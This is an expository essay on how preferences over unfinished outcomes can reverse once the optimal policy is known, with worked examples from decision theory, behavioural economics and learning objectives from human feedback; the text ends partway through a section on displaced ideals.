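# Preferences that shift when the optimal policy is known, and how to elicit stable ones

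## What does it mean for a preference to depend on a policy?

A policy-dependent preference is a preference between situations that changes when the policy people will follow from those situations changes, or when the decision maker's belief about that policy changes. Such preferences arise wherever people rank things before anyone knows the best policy or how much it can achieve, as when a board ranks half-built projects, or a person compares short clips of a robot so that a learning algorithm can infer what the robot should aim for. The ranking may reverse once the best policy is known. If someone has already given the first ranking to an optimiser as a fixed goal, the optimiser may pursue something that nobody wants. Decision theorists, economists, psychologists and machine-learning researchers have all worked on parts of this problem, mostly under different names.

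### Basic terms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* defines preferring A to B as finding A more desirable or choice-worthy than B. The decision maker is the person whose preferences are meant to guide the choice. A decision maker who judges examples for a learning algorithm is usually called an evaluator.

A policy is a rule that specifies what to do in every situation that may arise, including those that never do. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, write it as a function that gives each action a probability in each state. Following a policy from start to end produces a finished outcome stream, which contains everything that happens and leaves nothing to predict. An unfinished outcome is a stretch of events that stops while later events still matter. Those later events are its continuation, which depends on the policy followed from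 then on. Marklund and Van Roy give the example of a fragment of a chess game. A person who cares only about winning cannot rate the fragment without some idea of how the game will go from the last position, which surely depends on who is playing.

An objective is the numerical function that an optimiser maximises. The optimal policy for an objective is the one that scores highest on it in a given environment. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning where a program learns by trial and error, the objective is usually a sum of rewards. A state's reward is what the state is worth in itself, and its value also includes the reward expected to follow from it.

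Terminal and instrumental goals are easy to confuse from the outside. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream while an AI assistant watches. She may like the taste of vegetables, which makes eating them a terminal goal, something she wants for itself. Or she may dislike the taste and eat them for her health, which makes eating them an instrumental goal, with value but little reward. The assistant sees the same choice in both cases, but it should cook more vegetables in the first and, in the second, look for a healthier ice cream if she enjoys ice cream.

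Elicitation is any procedure for finding out what a decision maker prefers. A classic procedure uses lotteries. If someone ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam as holidays, we can ask her what chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam otherwise, would be exactly as good as Bangkok for certain. If she says 3/4, then on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, Bangkok is 3/4. Her answer still depends on forecasts, because a holiday that has yet to happen is an unfinished outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences gives the example of a trip to Florida as a lottery prize. How much a person wants to win it depends on the weather she expects there.

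### Expected utility and what it holds fixed

Expected utility theory is the orthodox account of rational choice under uncertainty. Applied to policies, it comes down to one formula:

EU(π) = Σ P(h | π) × u(h)

Here π is a policy, h is a possible finished outcome stream, P(h | π) is the probability of ending up with h by following π, and u(h) is the utility of h to the decision maker. For each policy, the decision maker multiplies P(h | π) by u(h) for every h and adds the results, then chooses the policy with the largest total. In *Preference Change*, Strohmaier and Messerli give the example of applying to a university. Admission has a probability of 0.4 and a utility of 20, while rejection after the effort of applying has a utility of −10. Applying therefore has an expected utility of 0.4 × 20 − 0.6 × 10 = 2, compared with 0 for staying at home.

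Using the formula means holding three things fixed at the moment of choice: the probabilities, the utilities, and the list of possible outcomes, including which features of each outcome are described. A standard rule can revise the probabilities when new evidence arrives, but the formula has no rule for revising the utilities or the list of outcomes. The theory also doesn't address whether the decision maker's values and beliefs were reasonable to begin with.

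*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) defines a goal as a preference over histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions, without reference to the environment. The environment and the policy determine only how likely each history is. If this is right, learning about a policy gives nobody a reason to change goals, and a preference that shifts with the policy must be over something less than a complete history.

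Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, asks what people's preferences must be between so that a person never prefers A to B and also B to A. Comparing policies alone doesn't guarantee this, because one policy may be better than another from one starting point and worse from a different one. Comparing trajectories alone doesn't either, because to judge a trajectory that risked a difficult region without entering it, an evaluator has to assume how the agent would have behaved there. Pitis therefore defines preferences over pairs of a state and the policy followed from it, but admits that there is no obvious way to ask people about such pairs.

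### Two projects

A decision maker has two projects under way. Project A has earned 4 so far and project B has earned 1. She expects each to earn 2 more, which would put A ahead by 6 to 3. Then someone works out the optimal policy, under which B earns 6 more and A still earns 2, which would put B ahead by 7 to 6.

| | Banked | Continuation she expected | Total she expected | Continuation under the optimal policy | Total under the optimal policy |
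|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 7 |

Her ranking of the projects has reversed, but she still ranks a finished total of 7 above 6 and 6 above 3, as she did before the news. In terms of Pitis's pairs, "B, run the way she had imagined" and "B, run optimally" were always different options, worth 3 and 7 to her, while A was worth 6. She first compared A with B as she had imagined it, and later with B run optimally. The reversal looks like a change of mind because the question was worded "A or B?" both times.

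The totals in the table are what Marklund and Van Roy call the bootstrapped return, the reward so far plus an estimate of the reward still to come. Many methods of learning objectives from human choices assume that people compare only the reward so far. Under that assumption, people should prefer A, with a reward of 4 against 1 for B, whatever they learn about policies, and the switch to B can only be a mistake or a change in taste. *SP3O* (2026) credits Knox and colleagues with the objection that people may still prefer one of two segments with equal reward so far if it ends in a better state.

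### Three causes of a shift

In the example, the preference changes only because a belief about the continuation is corrected. Strohmaier and Messerli call this derived preference change and illustrate it with two lottery tickets. A person has no preference between them until she learns that the left one has won. She always wanted a winning ticket but didn't know which one it was.

Some experimental evidence suggests that beliefs about later behaviour affect people's answers. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, showed people pairs of clips of a simulated self-driving car. One clip in each pair showed faster driving and the other more cautious driving, and both were legal. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched no film. The analysis included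 46 people per group, out of 259 recruits, and only the answers they gave with extreme confidence. People who had seen the crashes favoured the cautious clips more than people who had seen good driving did (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and the group that watched no film did not differ significantly from either of the others.

Watching the film of crashes may have reminded participants to care about crashes, as well as changing what they believed about the car. Dandekar and colleagues asked participants which skills the car still needed, and those who had seen it crash gave less favourable answers. That supports the explanation that beliefs changed, but it doesn't rule out that the reminder also had an effect.

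Learning what is attainable can also change a person's tastes. Suppose our decision maker used to value every unit equally. Offered a choice between a certain finished total of 6 and an even chance of 7 or 3, she would have taken the 6, since the gamble averages 5. Then she learns that 7 is attainable, and anything less begins to feel like failure. A finished 6 is now worth only 3.5 to her, while 7 and 3 are worth the same as before, so she takes the gamble, which is still worth 5. The probabilities haven't changed, but the utility of a finished 6 has dropped because 7 has become her reference point, the level against which she measures gains and losses. She still ranks 7 above 6 above 3, so a change in taste can alter a choice without changing the ranking of finished totals.

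The third cause is that the decision maker discovers a consideration she had overlooked. In the example where B leads A by 7 to 6, suppose she reads the optimal policy in full and learns that B's extra earnings come from night shifts that will keep the next street awake. She had not thought about noise, and she now puts A first again. The forecast of 7 was correct, and she already cared about the neighbours and would have said so a week earlier if asked, but her description of the outcomes did not include the effect on them. She was unaware of the noise in the sense used in Steele and Stefánsson's *Beyond Uncertainty*, where a person is aware of a possibility only if she could factor it into the decision without more evidence or reflection.

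Gaps of this kind seem to be common. In three studies reported in *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008), participants listed their aims for a decision that mattered to them and left out nearly half of those they later identified as relevant. They rated the missing aims almost as important as the ones they had thought of themselves. These ratings are stronger evidence than the count, because people easily agree that an aim is relevant once somebody mentions it. The same pattern appeared in a strategic decision at a high-tech firm.

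Not everyone would divide the causes this way. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that addiction, habit, fashion and the effects of marketing are all compatible with stable tastes and changing information, particularly about prices and incomes. That would leave only the first cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia casts doubt on this, because formal models of belief-driven change work only under fairly strong constraints. Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues, in *Preference Change*, object to models in which preferences change only when beliefs do, since preferences can also change when unforeseen possibilities come to light. Strohmaier and Messerli also accept causes other than belief, but group them differently. In their treatment of standard decision theory, a new ordering of consequences and a new set of states, acts or consequences both count as fundamental change, which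 puts the second and third causes in one class.

Some cases are hard to classify. The Encyclopedia describes a visitor who would rather stay at a friend's house for tea than go home, but who leaves in a hurry when the friend offers a choice of tea or cocaine. The added option changed how the visitor ranked tea against going home, probably by revealing something about the friend. That would make this a corrected belief, but an observer could mistake it for a change of taste caused by the available options.

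The remedy depends on the cause. After a mistaken forecast, the decision maker's view of 7, 6 and 3 still stands, so she needs a better forecast, and nobody has to ask her again what she wants. If her taste has changed, a better forecast won't help. Someone must decide whether the earlier or the later taste counts, or arrange for her to learn what is attainable before she commits herself. If she overlooked some considerations, the remedy is better questions, and Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, later tested techniques for drawing out the aims that people miss. If designers misdiagnose the cause and read the switch from A to B as a new fondness for B, they will build an objective that favours projects like B even where such projects have nothing more to earn.

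### Changing tastes and noisy answers

Preferences also change for reasons unconnected with any policy. Children lose interest in their favourite games, people tire of a brand of mustard, and appetite varies with blood sugar. A rough test is whether the preference would have changed even if the decision maker had learned nothing about what was attainable. Sometimes the passage of time is enough to reverse a preference. Today, a person may prefer one apple now to two tomorrow, but two apples in 51 days to one in 50. If she still weighs delays the same way on day 50, she will then prefer the one apple, even though she has learned nothing new.

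People's feedback can also simply be inconsistent. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) contains records of 50 people giving real-time feedback on an agent playing three simple games. The researchers picked eight moments from each game and matched each with the most similar moment at least 100 time steps away. People gave very different feedback on near-identical play, which the researchers take as strong evidence that human feedback is inconsistent. Much of the difference is probably noise, but an evaluator who had come to expect more or less of the agent by the later moment might also have scored the same play differently.

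Marklund and Van Roy allow for noise by treating choices as probabilistic. In the version they use for learning, a decision maker picks the better option with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the gap between the two scores. If the project scores are taken at face value, she picks A about 95 times in 100 when A leads 6 to 3, but picks B only about 73 times in 100 when B leads 7 to 6. Even after she has fully taken the optimal policy into account, more than a quarter of her answers will still favour A. One switched answer is therefore weak evidence of any shift, and detecting one takes repeated answers from before and after she learns what the policy can do.

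## Why does a ranking of unfinished outcomes change when the best policy is revealed?

In the example of the two projects, the decision maker ranked A above B because of what she expected to happen later in each, and she reversed the ranking when those expectations changed. Economists call a preference over situations "induced" when it derives from what the decision maker expects to do in them. The theory grew out of a question about income. People want income mainly for what they can buy with it, so their attitude to a risky income depends on their spending plans, especially on whether they must make them before they know what they will earn.

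Suppose a woman earns 4 this year and will earn either 4 or 12 next year, with equal chances. She can save and borrow without interest, and her utility from a year's spending is its square root. If she learns next year's income now, she spends 8 a year after good news and 4 a year after bad news, for an expected utility of about 4.83. If she learns it only next year, she does best to spend about 5.1 this year, and her expected utility falls to about 4.76. The amounts, the chances and her tastes are the same in both cases. Mossin (1969), in *A Note on Uncertainty and Preferences in a Temporal Context*, and Spence and Zeckhauser (1972), in *The Effect of the Timing of Consumption Decisions*, concluded that a person may satisfy every axiom of expected utility theory in her preferences over spending and still have preferences over incomes that no expected utility formula can represent.

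### A maximum over later actions

A smaller example shows where the formula breaks down. A market trader loads her van the night before, when she knows only the chance p of sun. A van full of ice cream gives her a utility of 10 if the sun shines and 0 if it rains, while a van full of books gives her 6 in any weather. These utilities already account for her attitude to risk. Ice cream has an expected utility of 10p, and books have 6. If she always loads the better of the two, a market with a chance p of sun is worth max(10p, 6).

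| Chance of sun | Worth with ice cream | Worth with books | Worth with the better load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.75 | 7.5 | 6 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 6 | 10 |

Suppose a seller has only ever thought of selling ice cream. She values a changeable market, with an even chance of sun, at 5 and a market where rain is certain at 0, so she prefers the changeable one. When she learns that she could sell books, she values both at 6. The option to sell books adds more value where ice cream does worse, so it adds 6 to the rainy market, 1 to the changeable one and nothing to a market where sun is certain.

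The ranking can reverse when another option is added. A craft fair that is worth 5.5 whatever she brings ranks above the changeable market while she sells only ice cream, but below it once she considers books. In general, a ranking reverses when the better policy raises the lower option's value, relative to the higher one's, by more than the original gap. Project B trailed Project A by 3, and the optimal policy added 4 to B and nothing to A.

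The trader also violates the independence axiom, which Machina (1985), in *Generalized Expected Utility Analysis and the Nature of Observed Violations*, describes as the cornerstone of expected utility theory. Under this axiom, someone who finds A at least as good as B must also find a chance of A, with C otherwise, at least as good as the same chance of B, with C otherwise. Suppose the market organiser tosses a coin after the trader has loaded her van. Heads sends her to the sunny market. Tails sends her to the rainy market under the first arrangement and to the changeable market under the second. She is indifferent between the rainy and changeable markets, so the axiom requires her to be indifferent between the arrangements. But she prefers the second, because it gives her an overall 0.75 chance of sun, which is worth 7.5, while the first gives her a 0.5 chance, which is worth 6.

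Her tastes are consistent, because with any given load she ranks every lottery by its expected utility. The axiom fails because she has to choose one load for both sides of the coin. If the organiser tosses the coin before she loads, she can take ice cream after heads and books after tails, and both arrangements are worth 8, the average of 10 and 6.

Machina (1984), in *Temporal Risk and the Nature of Induced Preferences*, gave preferences of this kind a general treatment. Write U(a, p) for the expected utility of action a when the probabilities are p, and W(p) for the largest such utility that any action offers. For a single action, U is linear in the probabilities. If p and q are two lotteries, mixed in proportions λ and 1 − λ, then

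U(a, λp + (1 − λ)q) = λU(a, p) + (1 − λ)U(a, q) ≤ λW(p) + (1 − λ)W(q)

This holds for every action, including the best one for the mixture, so W of the mixture cannot exceed the right-hand side either. W is therefore convex, which means its graph never rises above the line segment joining any two of its points. The gap between the segment and the graph is the value of learning, before acting, which of the two lotteries one faces. For the trader, an early coin toss is worth 8 − 6 = 2 under the first arrangement and 8 − 7.5 = 0.5 under the second. When the same action is best for both lotteries, the gap is zero and expected utility works as usual.

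Convexity causes trouble for elicitation. An analyst might find that the trader values the rainy market at 6 and the sunny market at 10, and use the expected utility formula to fill in the rest. That would put the changeable market at 8, so the analyst would choose it for her over a certain 7, even though she would rather have the 7. Asking about small changes in probability doesn't solve the problem. As Machina showed in the 1985 paper, smooth preferences that break the independence axiom still look like expected utility preferences near any one lottery, but the "local utility function" differs between lotteries. With induced preferences, the local function is the utility of whichever action is best at that lottery. The trader therefore seems to value sun at 10 and rain at 0 when the chance of sun is above 0.6, and seems not to care about the weather when it is below 0.6.

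### Wanting the news early

In *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory*, Kreps and Porteus (1978) built a theory for people who care when uncertainty resolves. They replaced ordinary lotteries with temporal lotteries, which specify when each piece of news arrives as well as the prizes and their chances. A coin toss today and a coin toss next month for the same prize in December are different temporal lotteries. To value a temporal lottery, they work backwards from the last date. At each date, they take the expected utility of what follows and apply an increasing function to it before averaging again. A person prefers early news if the function is convex and late news if it is concave. Suppose two continuations worth 0 and 2 are equally likely and the function squares its input. Early news gives the average of 0 and 4, which is 2. Late news gives the square of the average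 of 0 and 2, which is 1.

A year later, Kreps and Porteus (1979) found in *Temporal von Neumann-Morgenstern and Induced Preferences* that this theory could account for people wanting early news in order to plan, but not for failures of the independence axiom among lotteries that all resolve on the same date.

*Hidden actions and preferences for timing of resolution of uncertainty* (Ergin and Sarver, 2015) describes a student who wants to know her school before choosing where to live. School B is better than school A from either house, but each school is better with a house nearby. The 1978 theory can describe her preference for early news. Now suppose the journey matters more than the school. A place at A is worth 10 from the house near A, a place at B is worth 9 from the house near B, and either is worth nothing from the wrong house. She prefers a certain place at A to a certain place at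 B, so by the independence axiom she should also prefer an even chance of A or B to a certain place at B. But the even chance is worth only 5, because she must choose a house before she knows her school, so she takes the certain 9. The 1978 theory cannot describe this choice, since it keeps the independence axiom for lotteries that resolve on a single date.

Economists sometimes call preferences mixture averse if a mixture is never better than the better of its parts. Sarver (2018) bases a theory on a stronger form of this aversion. The student is averse to mixtures only because the student has to choose a house too soon.

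### When an observer cannot see the plan

Someone who sees only which lotteries a person picks can mistake an induced preference for a peculiar taste. Ergin and Sarver give the example of a person who may get a promotion in several years. If she can save or borrow, she has an obvious reason to want the news now. If she can do neither and still wants it, she seems to value early news for its own sake. But she may have plans the economist cannot see, such as buying durable goods that suit a higher income or preparing herself mentally. Ergin and Sarver prove that, under their axioms, one can represent any preference for early news as if the person took a hidden action between two rounds of news, though the proof doesn't establish that she takes one.

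Milne and Kelsey's *Induced Preferences and Decision-Making Under Risk and Uncertainty* describes a decision maker who follows Savage's axioms, a standard account of rational choice with subjective probabilities. If she can secretly influence how likely the outcomes are, an outsider may conclude that her probabilities don't add up. Yet nobody can exploit her with a Dutch book, a set of bets that she would accept one at a time but that together guarantee her a loss. Violating the independence axiom is therefore poor evidence that a person is confused about what she wants.

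Nonlinear choices are poor evidence of stable tastes too. *Inter-Temporal Preference for Flexibility and Risky Choice* (Kraus and Sagi, 1999) accommodates nonlinear induced preferences in a theory of changing tastes, where the range of tastes a person might come to have never widens and may shrink over time. Fixed tastes with a hidden plan can also explain nonlinear choices, so an observer needs to know what the person was planning to do to tell the two explanations apart.

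Planning does not explain every case. A planner can always ignore early news, so planning never gives her a reason to want it late. Someone who would rather not know yet must have another motive, such as keeping hope alive. Experimenters have also found violations of expected utility theory when the uncertainty resolves immediately, before any further spending decisions.

The hidden action can be thinking. The student might have to rank schools A and B before she knows whether B is open to her. Ergin and Sarver assume that each school is equally likely to be the better one for her, that the better school is worth 1 and the other 0, and that finding out which is better takes effort, which subtracts c from her total. If B is open to her with probability α, she gains α/2 − c on average by finding out, because the effort helps only if B is both open and better. If c is 0.2, she won't bother unless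 α is above 0.4, and until then A and B are tied as far as she knows. Once she hears that B is certainly open, she has a reason to find out which school she prefers, and she may well put B first even though her tastes haven't changed.

### Attaching the policy to the situation

If rankings of situations shift because they leave out the policy, one remedy is to have people rank each situation together with a policy. Pitis does this to satisfy asymmetry, the rule against preferring both A to B and B to A.

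Bare trajectories, which are records of what happened, can fail this test. Two traders load their vans on a day with a 20 per cent chance of sun. One takes ice cream, the sun comes out, and she earns 10. The other takes books and earns 6. The ice cream record shows the better result, but the books record shows the better decision, since ice cream would earn only 2 on average with that chance of sun. Pitis points out that it is unclear which comparison an evaluator should make, and an evaluator who switches between them will contradict herself.

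A ranking of policies alone isn't stable because it depends on the starting point. Pitis adds that averaging over possible starting points doesn't fix this, since the agent may now be in a part of the environment where the policy with the lower average is better.

Pitis calls a pair of a state s and a policy Π, written (s, Π), a prospect. It represents everything that might happen from that state under that policy, with the probability of each outcome. "The rainy market with ice cream" and "the rainy market with books" are different prospects, worth 0 and 6. As with the two versions of project B, the news about books changes only which prospect the trader expects to face, and both values stay the same.

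The independence axiom also becomes reasonable again, because a mixture of prospects keeps each policy attached to its own state. An even chance of "sunny with ice cream" and "rainy with books" is worth 8. When the organiser tossed the coin after the trader had loaded, she instead faced a single prospect of carrying one load to an unknown market.

For asymmetry to hold, Pitis also needs to assume Markov preference, which means that preferences over prospects do not depend on the date or on what happened before the agent reached the state. Without this assumption, someone who had curry for lunch might prefer soup for dinner, while someone who had soup for lunch might prefer curry, even though both have the same kitchen and recipes. When history matters, Pitis includes it in the state. Two histories count as the same state only if they end in the same place and lead to the same preferences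 between all policies from there. This always works in theory, but an environment with finitely many states may then need uncountably many.

Dynamic consistency is a separate axiom. It requires that if a person prefers one plan for what to do after an action to another, she still prefers it once she has taken the action but not yet seen where it leads. Someone who plans to wait for two apples on day 51 but then takes one apple on day 50 violates this axiom. The axiom allows a person to prefer a different plan once she sees the outcome, since a plan that was better on average may be worse if it rains.

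From these assumptions and the usual axioms of expected utility, Pitis derives a formula for the utility of taking action a in state s and following Π afterwards:

U(s, aΠ) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) × E[U(s′, Π)]

Here s′ is the next state, E is the expected value, R is the reward for the step, and Γ is a positive weight on the future that may differ between states and actions. For any one policy, the formula is linear in the expected utility of what follows. The bend in max(10p, 6) appears only when the trader picks the best policy separately for each p. Consistency over time does not guarantee a linear formula, because a person can be consistent without maximising expected utility (Chew and Epstein, 1989).

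How far real preferences depart from dynamic consistency is an empirical question. In one model of saving and investment, Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026) found that the inconsistency could be surprisingly small even when their conditions for avoiding it failed by realistic amounts.

### Can people judge prospects?

Pitis seems too pessimistic in conceding that there is no obvious way to ask people about prospects, at least when two policies start from the same state. Patients compare two courses of treatment for one illness, and boards compare two plans for one factory. An evaluator can watch several runs of each policy from that state and say which set of results she would rather risk. Pitis remarks that an agent acting in its environment only ever has to choose between prospects that share a starting state.

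Prospects that start from different states are harder to compare, but sometimes an earlier state leads to both states. The evaluator can then compare two plans from the earlier state, each of which goes to one of the later states and follows the relevant policy there. By Pitis's formula, her answer also depends on R and Γ for the first step, so the two first steps need to be alike, or she needs to know how they differ. If no state leads to both, the choice is hypothetical. Pitis imagines making it from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing where one will start, and notes that an agent's designer is already partly in that position because the designer can set what the agent believes about its past.

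Describing the policy is a bigger obstacle. With 20 states and two actions in each, there are more than a million ways to assign an action to every state. Under another of Pitis's axioms, the evaluator is indifferent between policies that produce the same course of events from where the agent starts, so she can ignore instructions for situations that will never arise. She still has to learn how likely the various courses of events are. If one policy succeeds 50 per cent of the time and another 60 per cent, a hundred runs of each will estimate the 10-point difference with a standard error of about 7 points. Detecting rare disasters takes far more runs.

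Existing methods mostly avoid the problem by asking about things other than prospects. Pitis lists studies that asked people to compare actions in a given state, whole policies, complete trajectories and partial trajectories. People comparing actions have to guess what the agent will do next, while those comparing policies have to guess where it will start. Dandekar and colleagues came closer by showing people a car's driving before asking about short clips, but this had only a small effect on the answers.

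Tests in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) indicate that software also has trouble judging prospects. The researchers trained a language model to do household tasks in a text-based environment. A second network, the critic, estimated how likely the current policy was to succeed from each state. To check these estimates, the researchers carried out actions the policy was considering at randomly chosen moments and let the policy continue three times after each one. Among 195 pairs of actions with different success rates, the critic ranked 57 per cent correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It ranked 71 per cent correctly in the quarter of pairs where its two estimates were furthest apart. Of the 12 pairs in which one action always led to success and the other never did, it ranked 11 correctly. Three continuations give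 only a rough success rate, so some of the critic's apparent errors may be errors in that measurement.

Weak judgements like these are still useful in quantity. The agent completed 70.4 per cent of its tasks when it chose among four candidate actions by the critic's rating of the actual next state, against 56.9 per cent when it chose by majority vote. If human judgement of prospects is similar, evaluators should be reliable on large differences and poor on small ones, and an elicitation procedure should give more weight to their answers about large differences.

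### The same state under a better policy

Gao and colleagues also point out that a critic estimates values for the current policy, so those values can change as the policy learns. In their tasks, the only reward is 1 for finishing within 40 steps and 0 for failing, so a state's value is the probability that the current policy will succeed from there. One task is to clean a plate and put it in a cabinet. Suppose an early policy often puts plates away dirty. It might succeed 20 per cent of the time from a state where the agent is holding a dirty plate at the sink, and 60 per cent of the time from one where it is holding a clean plate in a distant room. After more training, the figures might be 95 and 90 per cent, which would reverse the ranking of the two states.

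A ranking of states can change with the policy because a state's value is the policy's chance of success from it. Gao and colleagues tested one policy on 274 games before and after a single round of training on the actions that the critic preferred. Its success rate rose from 57.1 to 65.3 per cent, so the average value of the starting states rose by about 8 percentage points, although the games had not changed. The average doesn't show whether any two states changed places in the ranking, which would require the policy to improve more from one than from the other.

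During full training, Gao and colleagues keep updating the policy, the critic, and the world model, which is a network that predicts what each action will lead to. The critic learns mainly from the real results of finished attempts, and a finished attempt still earns 1 or 0 no matter how good the policy has become.

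## Can learning what is attainable change tastes themselves?

Expectations had no effect on the score of a finished household task in Gao and colleagues' tests, but they may affect how people judge their own finished outcomes. Someone who expected a salary of $60,000 and gets $50,000 will probably feel a loss, even if $50,000 is more than she has ever earned. Kőszegi and Rabin (2006), in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, use this kind of case to argue that an outcome's value to a person depends partly on what she recently expected. If they are right, news about the optimal policy can change how much a person values an outcome, as well as correct her forecast.

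### Expectations as the reference point

Kőszegi and Rabin split utility into two parts. Consumption utility, written m, is what something is worth to a person whatever she expected. Gain–loss utility, written μ, depends on how the outcome compares with her reference point. For an outcome c and a reference point r,

u(c | r) = Σ mₖ(cₖ) + Σ μ(mₖ(cₖ) − mₖ(rₖ))

Both sums run over the dimensions k of the outcome, such as shoes and money. In the simplest version, a gain of x adds ηx to her utility and a loss of x subtracts ηλx. The weight she gives to gains and losses is η, and λ is her loss aversion, which is above 1 if a loss lowers her utility more than an equal gain raises it. She compares each dimension separately, so a purchase can be both a gain in shoes and a loss in money.

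The reference point is what a person believed about the outcome between first thinking about the decision and shortly before the outcome arrives. If she was unsure, she compares the outcome with each outcome she had thought possible, weighted by its probability. For example, if she expected either $0 or $100 and receives $50, she feels some gain relative to $0 and some loss relative to $100.

The reference point depends on beliefs held in the recent past, so it lags behind the news. Kőszegi and Rabin describe someone who has long expected $100 and learns, five minutes before she was due to get it, that she won't. She changes her beliefs at once but still feels the loss. On this theory, a decision maker who has just learned what the optimal policy can achieve may answer questions from her old reference point, and answer them differently a month later.

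A higher reference point does not always make people gamble to reach it. In the earlier example, the decision maker learned that 7 was attainable and then preferred an even chance of 7 or 3 to a certain 6. In the simplest version of Kőszegi and Rabin's theory, with η = 1, λ = 2 and a firm expectation of 7, the 6 is worth 6 − 2 = 4 and the 3 is worth 3 − 8 = −5. The gamble is then worth (7 − 5)/2 = 1 on average, so she keeps the 6. She would gamble only if the first unit of shortfall hurt more than the next three together. The general theory allows this because each further unit of loss can hurt less than the one before.

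### A purchase that expectation decides

Suppose a pair of shoes is worth 10 to a shopper and costs 10, again with η = 1 and λ = 2. Buying the shoes doesn't change her total consumption utility, so her choice depends only on the gains and losses.

| What she expected | Buying | Not buying | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not to buy | 10 − 10, plus 10 for gaining shoes, minus 20 for losing money = −10 | 0 | Declines |
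| To buy | 10 − 10 = 0 | Minus 20 for losing shoes, plus 10 for gaining money = −10 | Buys |

Kőszegi and Rabin call a plan a personal equilibrium if a person who expects to follow it will want to follow it when the time comes. At a price of 10, buying and not buying are both personal equilibria.

The same is true over a wide range of prices. If the shopper expected not to buy, buying at price p scores (10 − p) + (10 − 2p), so she buys only if p is below about 6.67. If she expected to buy, buying scores 10 − p and not buying scores p − 20, so she buys at any price below 15. Between 6.67 and 15, her choice depends on what she expected, so an observer who sees her pay 14 cannot conclude that the shoes are worth 14 to her.

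Expectations would matter less if people could choose them. Kőszegi and Rabin define a person's preferred personal equilibrium as the plan with the highest expected utility among those she would carry out. When she knows the price, that plan is to buy if it is below 10. She then behaves as if she had only consumption utility, and her tastes look stable.

The effect returns when she is uncertain about the price. Suppose she expected the shoes to be either free or far too expensive, but the price turns out to be in between. If she had thought a free pair very unlikely, she will pay up to 6.67. If she had given it an even chance, she will pay up to 8.33, because she has grown attached to the idea of owning the shoes. Expecting a low price can also make her less willing to buy. She would pay up to 12 if she had been certain of paying 6, but only up to 11 if she had been certain of paying 3, because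 any given price looks worse compared with 3 than with 6.

These effects undermine a standard laboratory method for eliciting values, the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure. A participant names the most she would pay for an object, the experimenter draws a random price, and she buys at that price if it is no higher than hers. Under expected utility theory, her best answer is the same whatever prices she thinks likely. Kőszegi and Rabin point out that in their theory her answer depends on the prices she expects, so two experimenters who use different price ranges should get different values from the same person.

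An opportunity can even make her worse off. Suppose the shoes will cost either 0 or 5, with equal chances. Her only personal equilibrium is to buy at both prices, which gives her an average consumption utility of 7.5, minus 1.25 × (λ − 1) for the net loss she feels from comparing one price with the other. With λ = 2, her total is 6.25, so she still benefits from the opportunity. If λ were above 7, which would be extreme, she would be better off if the shop were closed.

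Someone who believes in stable tastes can reply that m and μ never change in these examples. Pitis attached a policy to each state, and one could likewise attach an expectation to each outcome. "6 after expecting 7" and "6 after expecting 6" would then be different items, always worth 4 and 6 respectively. This reply is sound, but a ranking of bare totals, collected before anyone knew what was attainable, still leaves out the expectations that affect how much the totals are worth.

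### Comparisons with options not taken

In regret theory, a person compares her result with what the option she rejected would have given her. David Bell published the theory in 1982, and Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published it independently the same year. Suppose our market trader can go to one of three markets, and sun, cloud and rain are equally likely.

| | Sun | Cloud | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
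| Market A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Market B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Market C | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Every market offers the same chances of 1, 2 and 3, so expected utility theory treats them as equally good. Suppose her regret is the square of any shortfall. If she picks A over B, she falls short by 1 in sun and by 1 in cloud, for an average regret of 2/3. If she picks B over A, she falls short by 2 in rain, for an average regret of 4/3. She therefore prefers A to B. By the same calculation, she prefers B to C, and C to A.

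Critics object that someone could charge her a small fee for each swap and keep leading her back to the market she started with. Her defenders can answer that going to A after rejecting B is a different experience from going to A after rejecting C, so she isn't contradicting herself. Her preferences also stop cycling once all three markets are open to her, at least if she measures regret against the best market she could have chosen. Her regret then averages 5/3 whichever market she chooses, so she is indifferent. But then learning about C has removed her preference for A over B.

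Bell, Loomes and Sugden later proposed theories of disappointment, in which a person compares the outcome with what she expected from the option she chose. Heffetz (2018) explains in *Are Reference Points Merely Lagged Beliefs Over Probabilities?* that those theories use the average of the expected outcomes as the reference point, while Kőszegi and Rabin use the whole distribution. Reward-learning researchers use "regret" differently, to mean how far a stretch of behaviour falls short of the optimal policy.

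The economist Amartya Sen showed that a choice can depend on the menu without regret or loss. A polite guest who likes cake but won't take the biggest slice picks the medium slice from a plate of three. If the host removes the large slice first, she takes the small one. Her manners and her liking for cake haven't changed, but her choices break a basic consistency condition, that an option chosen from a large set should still be chosen from any smaller set that contains it.

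Sen also gave the earlier example of tea or cocaine, in which the visitor learned something about the friend from the added option. Here the guest learns nothing new about cake when the large slice is added, but taking the medium slice no longer means taking the biggest one. An objective defined only over slice sizes cannot describe her behaviour, but one that also records whether she took the biggest slice can.

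### An ideal that moves with the options

In the 1970s, Milan Zeleny proposed that people who have several goals judge options by their distance from an ideal. The ideal combines the best attainable score on each goal, taken separately, so usually no single option reaches it. When the set of options changes, the ideal moves, and Zeleny called the result a displaced ideal.

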